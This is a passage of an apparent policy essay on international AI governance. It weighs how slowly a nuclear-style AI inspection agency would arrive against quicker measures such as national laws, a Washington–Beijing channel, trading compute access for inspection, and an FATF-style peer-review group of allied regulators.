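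If AI followed the nuclear timetable, starting from OpenAI's post of May 2023, the agency would open in 2034 and comprehensive inspections would begin in about 2047. The post called it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, by 2033. If that happened, the agency would open after the systems it was meant to control had been built.

Some people conclude from this that governments should start on an agency immediately because agencies take so long. Others conclude that governments should put their effort into measures that work sooner, such as national laws and the channel between Washington and Beijing. The second view seems the better guide to the next few years, though it doesn't rule out the first. Baerbock gave similar advice about protecting children from AI when she said there was no need to wait for a structure that all 193 states accept.

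Countries joined the nuclear agency because Eisenhower had offered them help with reactors and fuel in exchange for inspection. An AI agency could offer computing power on the same terms, which would suit the governments that put capacity-building first in Geneva. Computing power would be a less valuable offer than reactors were, because anyone can download a fairly capable model for free a few months after more advanced ones appear. Access to chips would still be valuable, but Washington would have to offer it.

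A smaller group could start without the United States, on the model of the Financial Action Task Force. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU could review one another's supervision of AI developers and publish the results, with no treaty and only a small staff. They would learn how to do such reviews and have standards ready if a later American government wanted to join. Until then, the regulators under review would have authority over few of the leading developers.
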